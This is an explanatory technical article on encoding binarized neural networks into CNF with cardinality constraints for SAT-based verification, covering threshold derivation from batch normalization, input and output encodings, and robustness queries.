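# Encoding binarized neural networks into CNF with cardinality-constraint encodings

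## What is a binarized neural network, and how can a SAT solver answer questions about it?

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights and activations take only two values, usually −1 and +1. An ordinary network multiplies and adds real numbers, while a BNN mostly compares signs and counts, which makes it small and fast. Each neuron turns two-valued inputs into a two-valued output, as a logic circuit does, so a BNN can be written as a logical formula. A SAT solver is a program that either finds values for a formula's variables that make the formula true or establishes that no such values exist. We can therefore write a question like "is there any input on which this network gives the wrong answer?" as a formula and use the solver to answer it.

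The first exact translations of BNNs into logical formulas came independently from *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) and *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017). The latter translates the network by way of a hardware circuit.

### What a layer computes

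Such networks are built because they need less memory and simpler hardware. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Binarized Neural Networks* that one-bit weights and activations need 32 times less memory than 32-bit ones. The networks also need almost no multipliers. The product of two values from {−1, +1} is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so a single XNOR gate (a gate that outputs 1 when its two input bits match) can compute it. On an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up about 200 of the chip's basic units, while an XNOR gate takes up one.

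Training a BNN is awkward because gradient descent changes weights in tiny steps, and a weight that must be −1 or +1 can't change by a tiny amount. Courbariaux and colleagues solved this by keeping a real-valued copy of every weight during training, updating the copy, and using only its sign in the network's computations. The loss in accuracy was small on MNIST, an easy and standard set of handwritten digits, where their two BNNs misclassified 0.96% and 1.40% of test images, against 0.94% for a comparable network without binarization. The loss was larger on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where the better BNN had an error of 10.15% and the best ordinary network in their comparison had 7.62%.

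Engineers still build BNNs where power is scarce. In *DBNN*, Ren, Meyer and Zamani (2026) designed one for brain implants, where it sorts electrical spikes by the neuron that fired them. It has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, a median accuracy of 98.7%, and an estimated power draw of 122 nanowatts.

A BNN stacks layers, and each layer performs three operations in a row. The linear map comes first: y = Ax + b, where x is the vector of inputs, A is a matrix whose entries are all −1 or +1, and b is a vector of real-valued biases. Batch normalization then rescales each yᵢ to

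zᵢ = αᵢ(yᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ + γᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of yᵢ in training, and αᵢ and γᵢ are numbers that the training process adjusts. Finally the sign function outputs +1 if zᵢ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise, and these signs are the inputs of the next layer. The output layer has no sign function. It computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

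Batch normalization reintroduces real numbers, but the neuron can still be encoded as a logical formula. After training, all four of its parameters are constants, and only the sign of zᵢ matters, so batch normalization just moves the threshold at which the neuron switches. Ren and colleagues use this in their chip, which implements batch normalization only as a threshold. Using it during training raised accuracy on their hardest synthetic recordings from 80.96% to 93.07%.

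Every binarized neuron with a sign activation has a threshold k, and it outputs +1 exactly when at least k of its n inputs agree with their weights. Cheng and colleagues give an example with five inputs, (+1, +1, −1, +1, +1), and weights (−1, +1, −1, −1, +1). Input and weight agree in three positions and disagree in two, so the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the neuron outputs +1. With two agreements the sum would be −1, so this neuron's threshold is 3. A statement of the form "at least k of these n things are true" (or "at most k") is a cardinality constraint.

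### Clauses and satisfiability

SAT solvers don't accept cardinality constraints directly, at least not the standard ones. They accept formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which has a very plain structure. A Boolean variable is true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", so it is true when at least one of them is. A CNF formula joins clauses with "and", so all of them must hold at once. Here is one with three variables, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

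(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

Two of the eight possible assignments to the three variables make every clause true, so the formula is satisfiable. One sets x₁ and x₃ true and x₂ false, and the other sets only x₂ true. Adding the clause (x₁ ∨ x₃) excludes the assignment in which only x₂ is true, and adding (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) excludes the other, so the resulting five-clause formula is unsatisfiable.

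Trying every assignment works for three variables. It is hopeless for a network with 1,000 binary inputs, which would mean 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases.

### How the solver searches

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) makes larger formulas tractable. It dates from the mid-1990s, and *SAT-ACT* (2026) still describes it as the basis of modern SAT solvers. The solver repeats three steps. It decides, guessing a value for an unassigned variable. It propagates, working out which other values the guess forces. If the forced values contradict each other, it learns a new clause from the conflict and backtracks.

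If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal must be true for the clause to be satisfied. Unit propagation applies this rule repeatedly until it yields nothing new.

Suppose the solver guesses that x₁ is true in the five-clause formula above. The literal ¬x₁ is then false, so (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) forces x₃ to be true and (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) forces x₂ to be true. But both literals in (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) are now false, which is a conflict. The solver traces the conflict back through the clauses that caused it, finds that it follows from the guess x₁ alone, and adds the one-literal clause (¬x₁) to the formula. With x₁ false, (x₁ ∨ x₂) and (x₁ ∨ x₃) force x₂ and x₃ to be true, so (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) fails again. No guess is left to undo, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. It made one guess, whereas checking every assignment would have taken eight trials.

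On bigger formulas, learned clauses also let the solver skip large parts of the search. Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, give an example in which the conflict appears after the fifth guess, but the learned clause involves only one variable from the fifth level and one from the second. The solver can therefore jump straight back to the second guess. Without the learned clause, the solver might have spent a long time revising the guesses in between, which had nothing to do with the conflict.

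### Why encodings add variables

A neuron's threshold still has to be written as clauses. Take "at least 3 of 5" again, with literals l₁ to l₅, each true when an input agrees with its weight. If at least three are true, then at most two are false, so any group of three must contain a true one. This gives ten clauses, one for each group of three: (l₁ ∨ l₂ ∨ l₃), (l₁ ∨ l₂ ∨ l₄), and so on. These clauses work well with unit propagation. Once l₁ and l₂ are false, three of the clauses have a single literal left, so the solver immediately infers l₃, l₄ and l₅.

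In general, "at least k of n" takes one clause for every set of n − k + 1 literals, which is the binomial coefficient C(n, n−k+1) clauses in total. No smaller set of clauses over the same variables works. For each set of n − k + 1 literals, the assignment that makes exactly those literals false is illegal, and a clause that excluded two of these assignments would also exclude a legal one. Encoding a neuron takes more clauses, since its output must be true when the count reaches k and false when it doesn't. The second direction adds another C(n, k) clauses, which makes twenty for the neuron with five inputs.

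Twenty clauses are manageable, but k tends to be near half of n, where binomial coefficients are largest. Encoding "at least 10 of 20" takes 167,960 clauses. For a neuron with 100 inputs, which is a modest size, encoding "at least 50 of 100" takes about 10²⁹.

The solution is to add auxiliary variables, which stand for intermediate results such as "at least 3 of the first 7 literals are true". Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*, gave the condition they have to meet. An assignment of the original variables must satisfy the constraint exactly when the auxiliary variables can be set so that every clause holds. The auxiliary variables therefore don't change which inputs are legal. They let the formula store partial counts, much as someone tallying votes keeps a running total instead of listing every possible majority.

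Auxiliary variables save clauses even for the simplest constraint, "at most one of n". Without them, the encoding needs a clause for every pair, which is 4,950 clauses for n = 100. Sinz's encoding adds 99 variables and needs only 296 clauses. That number can't be reduced much further, because Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, proved that every encoding of this constraint has at least 2n + √(n+1) − 2 clauses when n is 8 or more, or 209 for n = 100. They also note that in experiments solvers do much better on linear-size encodings than on the pairwise one. For thresholds near n/2 the saving is far greater, since auxiliary variables reduce the number of clauses from exponential to polynomial.

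### A counterexample or a proof

With every neuron in clauses, the rest of the method is short. Join the clauses of all the neurons with "and", using the output variables of one layer as the input variables of the next. The result is a formula that is true exactly when y is the output that the network computes from the input x. Then write the property of interest as clauses too, but negated, so that they describe a failure. The formula for the solver is

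(the network computes y from x) ∧ (x and y violate the property)

The property might be that small changes to an image never change its label. Another example, from Cheng and colleagues, is that no image scores highly as both a stop sign and a priority road sign.

If the solver finds a solution, the values of x in it are a counterexample, an input on which the network fails. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the property holds for every input that the formula covers. Both conclusions depend on the translation being exact. Many verifiers for ordinary networks save time by using approximations, which can leave the question undecided. According to *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), even exact verifiers generally don't model floating-point rounding errors, so a network that passes verification may still fail when it runs. The computations inside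 a BNN avoid these errors because they only involve counting.

A counterexample is easier to trust than an answer of "unsatisfiable" because anyone can check it by running the network on it. An "unsatisfiable" answer can't be checked this way, and solvers have bugs, so modern solvers write out their reasoning as a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built such a pipeline for BNNs and obtained checked proofs for 99% of the unsatisfiable queries in their benchmark. While building it, they found a bug in their own solver, which seems like a fair argument for checking proofs.

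Writing the formula is easier than solving it. Jia and Rinard compute the constraints in one pass over the network's weights, and with auxiliary variables the clauses can be written in polynomial time. The formula can still be large, though. Those of Narodytska and colleagues averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses for networks with only 500 hidden neurons.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Goyal and Dutta (2026) prove NP-completeness in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* by translating in the opposite direction, from any CNF formula to a BNN. Each variable becomes an input. A clause with three literals becomes a neuron that computes sign(a + b + c + 2), where a, b and c are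 the literals' values, and this is −1 only when all three are −1. A final neuron adds the outputs of the m clause neurons, subtracts m − 1 and takes the sign, so it outputs +1 only if they all do. The network can therefore output +1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This makes questions about BNNs as hard as SAT in the worst case, and no encoding will make all of them easy.

An encoding can still make particular questions easier, sometimes much easier. Cheng and colleagues trained a network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST, and asked whether any image could give two output classes a score of at least 90% each. The solver proved in about two minutes that none of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs could. When they lowered the threshold to 60%, the solver ran for 90 minutes without an answer. They then rewrote the formula so that neurons with partly identical weights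 shared part of their counting, and the solver found a counterexample in under eleven minutes. The rewriting didn't always help. On a larger network for traffic signs, it slowed one proof from 31 minutes to 41. These are single runs with one solver, so the exact times are weak evidence, but each rewrite changed only the clauses, not the network or the question.

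## How does a neuron with a sign activation become a counting constraint?

After training, a binarized neuron consists of a row of weights and five real numbers: the bias b and the batch-normalization constants α, μ, σ and γ. A cardinality constraint needs only a list of literals and a whole number k. Narodytska and colleagues derived the conversion for the hidden layers of a BNN, and later encodings mostly repeat their derivation with small changes. The output layer compares sums instead of taking signs, so its encoding differs slightly.

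The neuron has inputs s₁, …, sₙ and weights a₁, …, aₙ, all −1 or +1 for now. Its weighted sum is S = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ.

### Five parameters become one threshold

The neuron outputs +1 exactly when its normalized value is at least zero:

α(S + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0

The standard deviation σ is positive. If the scale α is positive too, we can multiply both sides by σ/α and move the constants to the right, which leaves

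S ≥ C, where C = μ − b − σγ/α

The bias is redundant because μ is the average of S + b in training. A larger bias would raise μ by the same amount, so μ − b would still equal the average of S. The neuron therefore switches at its average weighted sum, shifted by σγ/α.

*FINN* (2016), a framework for running BNNs on FPGAs, stores only the threshold, as does the chip by Ren and colleagues. Comparing a 16-bit sum with the threshold takes 6 lookup tables, the small logic units that make up most of an FPGA. Computing the normalized value and its sign instead takes 40 lookup tables, 55 one-bit registers and two dedicated arithmetic blocks.

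Training can also leave α negative. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when S ≤ C, with the same formula for C. If α is zero, the normalized value is γ whatever the inputs are, so the output is always +1 if γ ≥ 0 and always −1 otherwise. A one-literal clause then encodes the neuron.

### Rounding without error

The threshold C is a real number such as 0.4, but S is an integer because it is the sum of n terms, each −1 or +1. An integer is at least 0.4 exactly when it is at least 1. In general, S ≥ C holds exactly when S ≥ ⌈C⌉ (C rounded up), and S ≤ C holds exactly when S ≤ ⌊C⌋ (C rounded down). Rounding C this way does not change the neuron's output on any input.

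Flipping one input changes S by 2, so a neuron with five inputs can only produce the sums −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. Every C above −1 and up to 1 therefore gives the same neuron. A small floating-point error in computing C doesn't change the neuron unless C is very close to one of the possible sums.

The direction of rounding is easier to get wrong. Narodytska and colleagues give ⌊C⌋ for negative α but don't write out the reversed inequality, so anyone who implements their formulas literally will encode those neurons incorrectly. *Portfolio solver for verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Kovásznai, Gajdár and Narodytska, 2021) states both cases, using "at least" with C rounded up for positive α and "at most" with C rounded down for negative α.

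### From signs to literals

A SAT solver has no variables with the values −1 and +1, so each input needs a Boolean variable xⱼ that is true when sⱼ = +1. If we treat true as 1 and false as 0, then sⱼ = 2xⱼ − 1. Substituting this into S ≥ C and dividing by two gives

(sum of the xⱼ with weight +1) − (sum of the xⱼ with weight −1) ≥ (C + a₁ + … + aₙ)/2

The minus sign is the remaining obstacle, since a cardinality constraint can only add. But a variable and its negation always add up to 1, so −xⱼ equals ¬xⱼ − 1. Each negative weight becomes a negated literal and a constant −1, which moves to the right-hand side. With N for the number of negative weights, the result is

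(sum of the xⱼ with weight +1) + (sum of the ¬xⱼ with weight −1) ≥ ⌈(C + a₁ + … + aₙ)/2⌉ + N

The left-hand side now counts true literals. It is an integer, so rounding up on the right is again exact.

This is the form in which Narodytska and colleagues leave the threshold, but for weights of −1 and +1 it simplifies. The weights add up to n − 2N, so the two occurrences of N cancel:

k = ⌈(C + n)/2⌉

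A quicker derivation uses the literal lⱼ, either xⱼ or ¬xⱼ, that is true when input j matches its weight. The product aⱼsⱼ is then 2lⱼ − 1 for either weight, so S is twice the number of matches minus n. *FINN* computes its stored thresholds the same way, by averaging C with the fan-in, so the chip can count matching bits instead of adding signed numbers. For 128 inputs, this reduces the adder from 759 lookup tables to 376.

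With v as the Boolean variable for the output, the whole neuron is

v ↔ (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ ≥ k)

This is a reified cardinality constraint, meaning that v is true exactly when the cardinality constraint holds. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "conditional cardinality constraint".

A neuron is an OR of its literals when k = 1 and an AND when k = n. The two-input neuron that Narodytska and colleagues use as their example has weights (+1, −1) and C ≈ −1.27, so k = 1 and the neuron is x₁ ∨ ¬x₂. If k ≤ 0 or k > n, the output is the same for every input, and a one-literal clause is enough to encode it.

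When α is negative, the neuron's constraint is "at most ⌊(C + n)/2⌋ of the literals are true". Kovásznai and colleagues convert this to an "at least" constraint by negating every literal, since at most c of n literals are true exactly when at least n − c of their negations are. *FINN* instead flips the signs of all the neuron's weights, which is equivalent.

The published formulas deserve a check before anyone copies them into code. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, print a threshold that subtracts N where it should add it. Their own example exposes the slip. It has a neuron with weights (+1, −1, +1) that outputs +1 when S ≥ 0, which is a majority vote, so k should be 2. The printed formula gives 0, and a neuron with k = 0 is always on. (The example's other neuron really is always on. It needs S ≥ −3, and three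 inputs can't produce less.)

### Why k tends to be near n/2

When C is zero, k is half the fan-in, rounded up. Raising C by 2 raises k by 1, so a neuron with 1,000 inputs and C = 20 has k = 510.

Most thresholds in dense networks are probably near the middle of their range. If inputs agree with their weights about half the time, the average of S is near zero, and batch normalization sets C to that average shifted by σγ/α. When γ equals α, the shift is one standard deviation of S. For 1,000 independent random inputs, that is about 32, which moves k by about 16. Thresholds near the middle also take the most clauses to encode.

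### A neuron with five inputs

Take a neuron with weights (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1), and suppose training ended with b = 0.1, μ = 1, σ = 2, α = 1 and γ = 0.25. Then C = 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4, and k = ⌈(0.4 + 5)/2⌉ = ⌈2.7⌉ = 3. The third and fifth weights are negative, so the third and fifth literals are negated:

v ↔ (x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ + x₄ + ¬x₅ ≥ 3)

Two inputs are enough to see both outcomes:

| Input (s₁, …, s₅) | Weighted sum S | Is S ≥ 0.4? | True literals | At least 3? |
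|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1) | 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | yes | x₁, ¬x₃, x₄ | yes |
| (+1, +1, +1, −1, +1) | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | no | x₁, x₂ | no |

Now make α and γ negative, with α = −1 and γ = −0.25. C is still 0.4, but the neuron outputs +1 when S ≤ 0.4. That means at most ⌊2.7⌋ = 2 agreements, or equivalently

v ↔ (¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ + ¬x₄ + x₅ ≥ 3)

Rounding 2.7 up to 3 here would allow three agreements, so the formula would differ from the network on the 10 of 32 inputs that have exactly three.

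Errors like that matter even more when the question is how many inputs violate a property, not just whether one exists. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) answers such questions by counting a formula's solutions. Its worked example has three weights of +1, with b = −2, μ = −0.37, σ = 1, α = 0.8 and γ = 2. This gives C = −0.37 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.87, and k = ⌈1.065⌉ = 2. The paper calls the rounding a "sound approximation", but it is exact, since the rounded constraint has the same solutions.

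### Activations of 0 and 1, and weights of 0

Jia and Rinard train their networks with activations of 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, and they also allow weights of 0. An activation is then already a Boolean value, and the neuron computes the sum

T = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ

Batch normalization folds into a threshold on T just as before. Call it C′. For a positive scale the neuron is on when T ≥ C′, and each term of T turns into a literal directly. A weight of +1 contributes xⱼ, a weight of −1 contributes ¬xⱼ − 1, and a weight of 0 contributes nothing, so its input drops out of the constraint. Moving the constants to the right gives

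k = ⌈C′⌉ + N

where N is again the number of negative weights. A negative scale has the same effect as in the other derivation: "at least" becomes "at most" and the rounding goes down. (Anyone comparing the papers should watch the letters, since Jia and Rinard write γ for the scale and β for the shift, while Narodytska and colleagues write α and γ.)

This notation is simpler mainly because nothing needs halving. The two notations can express the same neurons, because T = (S + a₁ + … + aₙ)/2. In the five-input neuron, a threshold of 0.4 on S becomes (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 on T. Rounding up gives 1, and adding the number of negative weights, 2, gives k = 3 as before.

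Weights of 0 can be used with either choice of activations. Narodytska and colleagues (2020) combine them with activations of −1 and +1, setting a weight to 0 whenever its real-valued training copy is smaller in absolute value than a fixed cutoff. The formula k = ⌈(C + n)/2⌉ still holds if n counts only the non-zero weights. If the fourth weight of the five-input neuron were 0 and C stayed at 0.4, the neuron would need ⌈2.2⌉ = 3 agreements out of four instead of three out of five, so it would be harder to switch on.

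Activations of 0 and 1 help most with zero padding. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image, and at the border part of the filter hangs over the edge. Ordinary networks fill the missing positions with zeros. A BNN with activations of −1 and +1 has no zero, so *FINN* pads with −1 or +1, and early experiments suggested that this made very little difference to accuracy. With activations of 0 and 1, a padded position is a variable fixed to false, so we remove its literal from the constraint. If its weight is −1, we also reduce k by one, because the literal ¬xⱼ is already true.

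This advantage, which Jia and Rinard credit to their encoding, seems to belong to their networks. An encoder could also handle true zeros among activations of −1 and +1 by giving neurons at the border a smaller fan-in, but the network itself would then need three activation values, which do not fit into one bit.

The same arithmetic works outside SAT. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) describes neurons with weights of −1, 0 and +1 by linear inequalities over integer variables. The formulation rounds the threshold on 2T up to an even number and subtracts 1 to get an odd number R, which 2T can never equal because 2T is always even. The neuron is on when 2T ≥ R + 1 and off when 2T ≤ R − 1. With the five weights above and a bias of zero, R is 1, so the neuron is on when 2T is at least 2, which is again the condition "at least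 3 of 5", and off when 2T is at most 0.

Those inequalities are exact but not easy to solve. Each one must apply only when the output has a particular value, so it includes a large constant that makes it hold automatically otherwise. Integer programming solvers start by letting the variables take fractional values, and Kim and Luedtke report that these constants leave a large gap between the best fractional solution and the best integer solution.

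### Weights with several bits

Counting works because every agreement between an input and its weight adds the same amount to the sum. If weights can take values like 3 or −2, the number of agreements does not determine the output.

Suppose the five-input neuron had weights (+3, +1, −2, +1, −1) and the same C = 0.4. Negative weights still become negated literals, but each literal keeps the size of its weight as a coefficient. The sizes add up to 8, which takes the place of n in the formula, and the threshold is ⌈(0.4 + 8)/2⌉ = 5:

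v ↔ (3x₁ + x₂ + 2¬x₃ + x₄ + ¬x₅ ≥ 5)

Making x₁ and ¬x₃ true is now enough, whereas making x₂, x₄ and ¬x₅ true gives a sum of only 3. This is a pseudo-Boolean constraint, a linear inequality with integer coefficients over Boolean variables. A cardinality constraint is the special case in which all the coefficients are 1.

A weighted constraint can be turned back into a counting constraint by repeating each literal as many times as the size of its weight. For example, a weight of 3 on x₁ means listing x₁ three times, and a weight of −2 on x₃ means listing ¬x₃ twice. This is fine for small weights, but with 8-bit weights, whose size can reach 127, a neuron with 100 inputs could need 12,700 literals.

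*Formal verification for quantized neural networks* (Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó, 2023) avoids the problem by keeping the weights at −1, 0 and +1 and allowing more values only for the activations. (A quantized network has numbers that take only a few values, so a BNN is the extreme case.) In the experiments, an activation can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Four Boolean variables represent it, one for each of the cutoffs −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and each is true when the neuron's normalized value reaches its cutoff. The activation is half the number of true variables, minus 1.

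This is a unary count, so the earlier derivation applies almost unchanged. Each input contributes four literals instead of one, all negated if the weight is −1. Each output variable gets its own reified cardinality constraint, and a neuron's four constraints share the same literals and differ only in k. However, a neuron with five inputs goes from one constraint over 5 literals to four constraints over 20 literals each, which is 16 times as many literals in total. Eight variables per activation would make it 64 times as many as in the original constraint, so the method suits networks with only a few activation levels.

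In a small experiment, they trained a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons to 91% accuracy on MNIST and took 20 images that it classified correctly. For each image they asked whether changing every pixel by at most 1, 3 or 5 grey levels could change the answer. MiniCARD, a solver that handles cardinality constraints directly, was the fastest they tried and hit the 20-minute limit only once. Every query was satisfiable, meaning that a misleading change existed. The experiment therefore shows that the encoding can find counterexamples, but not how long a proof of robustness would take. The result is also a little awkward for the paper, which proposes quantized networks partly because they might be more robust than BNNs.

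Other work on quantized networks uses more general solvers instead of counting. *QVIP* (2022) encodes each neuron as four linear inequalities over integers, with Boolean variables for the steps of its activation function. Even a toy example with four such neurons uses 64 of these variables per neuron. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) uses SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving with theories such as integer or bit-vector arithmetic. It also proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property is a formula about bit vectors. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, and most complexity theorists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems such as finding a counterexample for a BNN.

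## How are the input, the output comparison and the question itself encoded?

Each hidden neuron is now a reified cardinality constraint over the outputs of the previous layer. The formula must still encode the input pixels, the choice of output class, and the question itself.

### Pixels

A pixel in a greyscale image usually has a value from 0 to 255, while the literals of a cardinality constraint are only true or false. The simplest fix is to make the pixels binary too. Narodytska and colleagues put a batch normalization and a sign function before the first layer, which together compare every pixel with a threshold. Accuracy fell by less than one percent, to 95.7% on MNIST. Binary pixels also shrink the search, because in a question where each pixel may change by at most 5 grey levels, only pixels close to their threshold can flip, and the rest become constants.

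Jia and Rinard keep more of the image. They scale the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and round each one to the nearest multiple of a step s. The formula then only has to represent the number of steps, an integer p. If p can lie anywhere from a to b, it takes b − a Boolean variables:

p = a + t₁ + t₂ + … (one variable for each step from a to b)

Take a pixel that may have the values 3, 4, 5 and 6, so that p = 3 + t₁ + t₂ + t₃. As it stands, the value 4 has three representations, because any one of the three variables could be the true one. Jia and Rinard remove the duplicates with a clause (tᵢ ∨ ¬tⱼ) for every i < j, so a variable can be true only if all the earlier ones are. In the example these are

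(t₁ ∨ ¬t₂) ∧ (t₁ ∨ ¬t₃) ∧ (t₂ ∨ ¬t₃)

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the clauses, one for each value. They fill up from the left like the column of a thermometer, which is why this is called thermometer coding. The middle clause is redundant because it follows from the other two. A pixel with all 256 grey levels needs 254 clauses for neighbouring variables, compared with 32,385 for all pairs.

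Ordinary binary numbers would need far fewer variables, eight instead of 255. But their bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on, so the first layer would consist of pseudo-Boolean constraints. In unary every variable is worth one step, and the first layer can count like the others. Suppose a neuron has weights +1 and −1 and is on when p − q ≥ 4, where p is the pixel above and q is a pixel that can be 0 or 1, with the single variable u. Substituting gives 3 + t₁ + t₂ + t₃ − u ≥ 4, and negating u as in a hidden neuron turns this into

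t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + ¬u ≥ 2

Using 255 variables per pixel increases the fan-in. With 784 pixels, a first-layer neuron would have 199,920 literals as inputs. Jia and Rinard avoid this with a coarse rounding step s, slightly more than twice the largest change they allow to a pixel. For MNIST, the largest change is 0.3 and s is 0.61. A pixel's range then contains at most one rounding boundary, so one variable per pixel is enough.

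Often a pixel needs no variable at all. A black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.3, but the first boundary is at 0.305, so it still rounds to 0. Some of the robustness that a solver proves for these networks therefore comes from the rounding, and not from anything the network learned. (It is still real robustness, as the rounding is part of the network.)

Keeping grey levels seems to help accuracy. Jia and Rinard's fully connected MNIST network, with pixels quantized in steps of 0.1, reached 97.14% accuracy with 18,000 non-zero parameters. An earlier network of the same shape with binary pixels reached 95.2% with 20,000. The two networks were also trained differently, so the pixels may not explain the whole gap.

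### Comparing class scores

The output layer computes a score yᵢ for each class i, which is a weighted sum plus a bias bᵢ. For each pair of classes, Narodytska and colleagues introduce a Boolean variable d(i, j) that is true when yᵢ ≥ yⱼ. They obtain its constraint by subtracting one row of weights from the other, so the formula doesn't need to include the scores themselves.

Take an output layer with four inputs s₁, …, s₄, each −1 or +1, and two classes:

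| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of class 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Weights of class 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 0 | −2 | +2 | −2 | −0.3 |

Where two weights are equal the difference is 0, and where they are opposite it is +2 or −2. The first input adds the same amount to both scores, so it drops out. Class 1 wins when −2s₂ + 2s₃ − 2s₄ ≥ 0.3. All remaining coefficients have the same size, so we can halve both sides and convert the signs to literals as for a hidden neuron:

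d(1, 2) ↔ (¬x₂ + x₃ + ¬x₄ ≥ 2)

In general, if the two rows differ in m places, the threshold is k = ⌈(m + (bⱼ − bᵢ)/2)/2⌉, and each literal is true when its input agrees with class i. Here m = 3 and k = ⌈3.15/2⌉ = 2. If some weights are 0, differences of ±1 can appear alongside differences of ±2. The encoder can then list the literal for a ±2 difference twice, as with other small integer weights.

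An exact encoding has to break ties the way the deployed network does. For example, if two classes have equal biases and their rows differ in two places, one agreement makes the scores equal. Requiring a score "at least as high" then gives k = 1, and requiring a "higher" score gives k = 2. Narodytska and colleagues assume that ties don't occur, while Jia and Rinard require a strictly higher score.

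Batch normalization in the last layer can prevent the subtraction from simplifying the comparison. It turns each score into κᵢyᵢ + βᵢ, where κᵢ is the scale divided by the standard deviation. If κ₁ is 1 and κ₂ is 1.5, the differences in the example become −0.5, −2.5, +2.5 and −2.5. The first input no longer cancels out, and the coefficients differ in size, so the comparison becomes a pseudo-Boolean constraint.

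Jia and Rinard therefore use one scale and one variance for the whole last layer, so a common positive factor multiplies both scores and cancels when they are compared. The means and shifts can still differ between classes, because they only move the threshold. The restriction doesn't seem to lower accuracy. A small convolutional network reached 55.22% on CIFAR-10 with it and 54.74% with ordinary batch normalization, and the difference between these single runs is probably noise. Removing batch normalization from the last layer lowered the accuracy to 52.04%.

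### Robustness

Questions about a network differ in how many copies of it they need, how many pairs of classes they compare, and whether they add any counting of their own. For a network with 784 pixels and ten classes, the main ones need the following:

| Question | Copies of the network | Class comparisons | Further cardinality constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most r binary pixels change the answer? | 1 | 9 | one, over 784 literals |
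| Can small changes to all pixels change the answer? | 1 | 9 | none |
| Can one change fool a given share of a set of images? | one per image | 9 per image | one, over the images |
| Do two networks ever disagree? | 2 | 45 per network | none |
| Do these pixel values settle the answer? | 1 | 9 | none |

Say that BNN(x) stands for the clauses of the network with input x, including the class comparisons. We have an image p that the network correctly assigns to class c, and we want to know whether a similar image gets a different answer. Ranking all ten classes would take 45 comparisons, one for each pair. But as Narodytska and colleagues point out, it is enough that c isn't at the top. If any class beats c, then c has lost, whichever class comes first. Nine comparisons and one clause express this:

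wrong(c) = "d(i, c) is true for at least one class i other than c"

The Hamming distance between two binary images is the number of pixels in which they differ. Robustness within Hamming distance r becomes the formula

BNN(x) ∧ (m₁ + … + m₇₈₄ ≤ r) ∧ wrong(c)

where mⱼ is true when pixel j has changed. Because p is a fixed image, mⱼ is simply xⱼ if the pixel was 0 and ¬xⱼ if it was 1. The distance limit is thus a cardinality constraint with a large fan-in, though it needs no output variable because it must always hold. It replaces an enormous enumeration. About 80 million images lie within distance 3 of a given one, and about 2.5 trillion within distance 5.

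The maximum norm instead limits the largest change to any single pixel. With grey levels from 0 to 255 and a limit of ε, the formula is

BNN(x) ∧ (max(0, pⱼ − ε) ≤ xⱼ ≤ min(255, pⱼ + ε) for every pixel j) ∧ wrong(c)

Each pixel has its own range, so restricting the input requires no cardinality constraint. The ends of the range are the a and b of the thermometer coding. A limit on the total change over all pixels would require a cardinality constraint on the number of flipped variables, since changing a pixel by three levels flips exactly three of its variables.

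An exact solver can find a network much less robust than an attack suggests. On Jia and Rinard's larger MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.3, a standard gradient-based attack left 87.90% of the test images correctly classified. The solver finished every case and found that only 77.59% were robust, so the attack missed a misleading change for about one image in ten.

More elaborate attacks mostly need more comparisons. Jia and Rinard also paired two networks and rejected any image on which the two disagreed. To fool the pair, an attacker must make both networks choose the same wrong class, so for some class i other than c, d(i, j) must be true in both networks for every other class j. This encoding has to identify the winning class, but it needs no counting beyond the comparisons. Attacks succeeded on 17.21% of images, compared with 22.41% for the better of the two networks alone.

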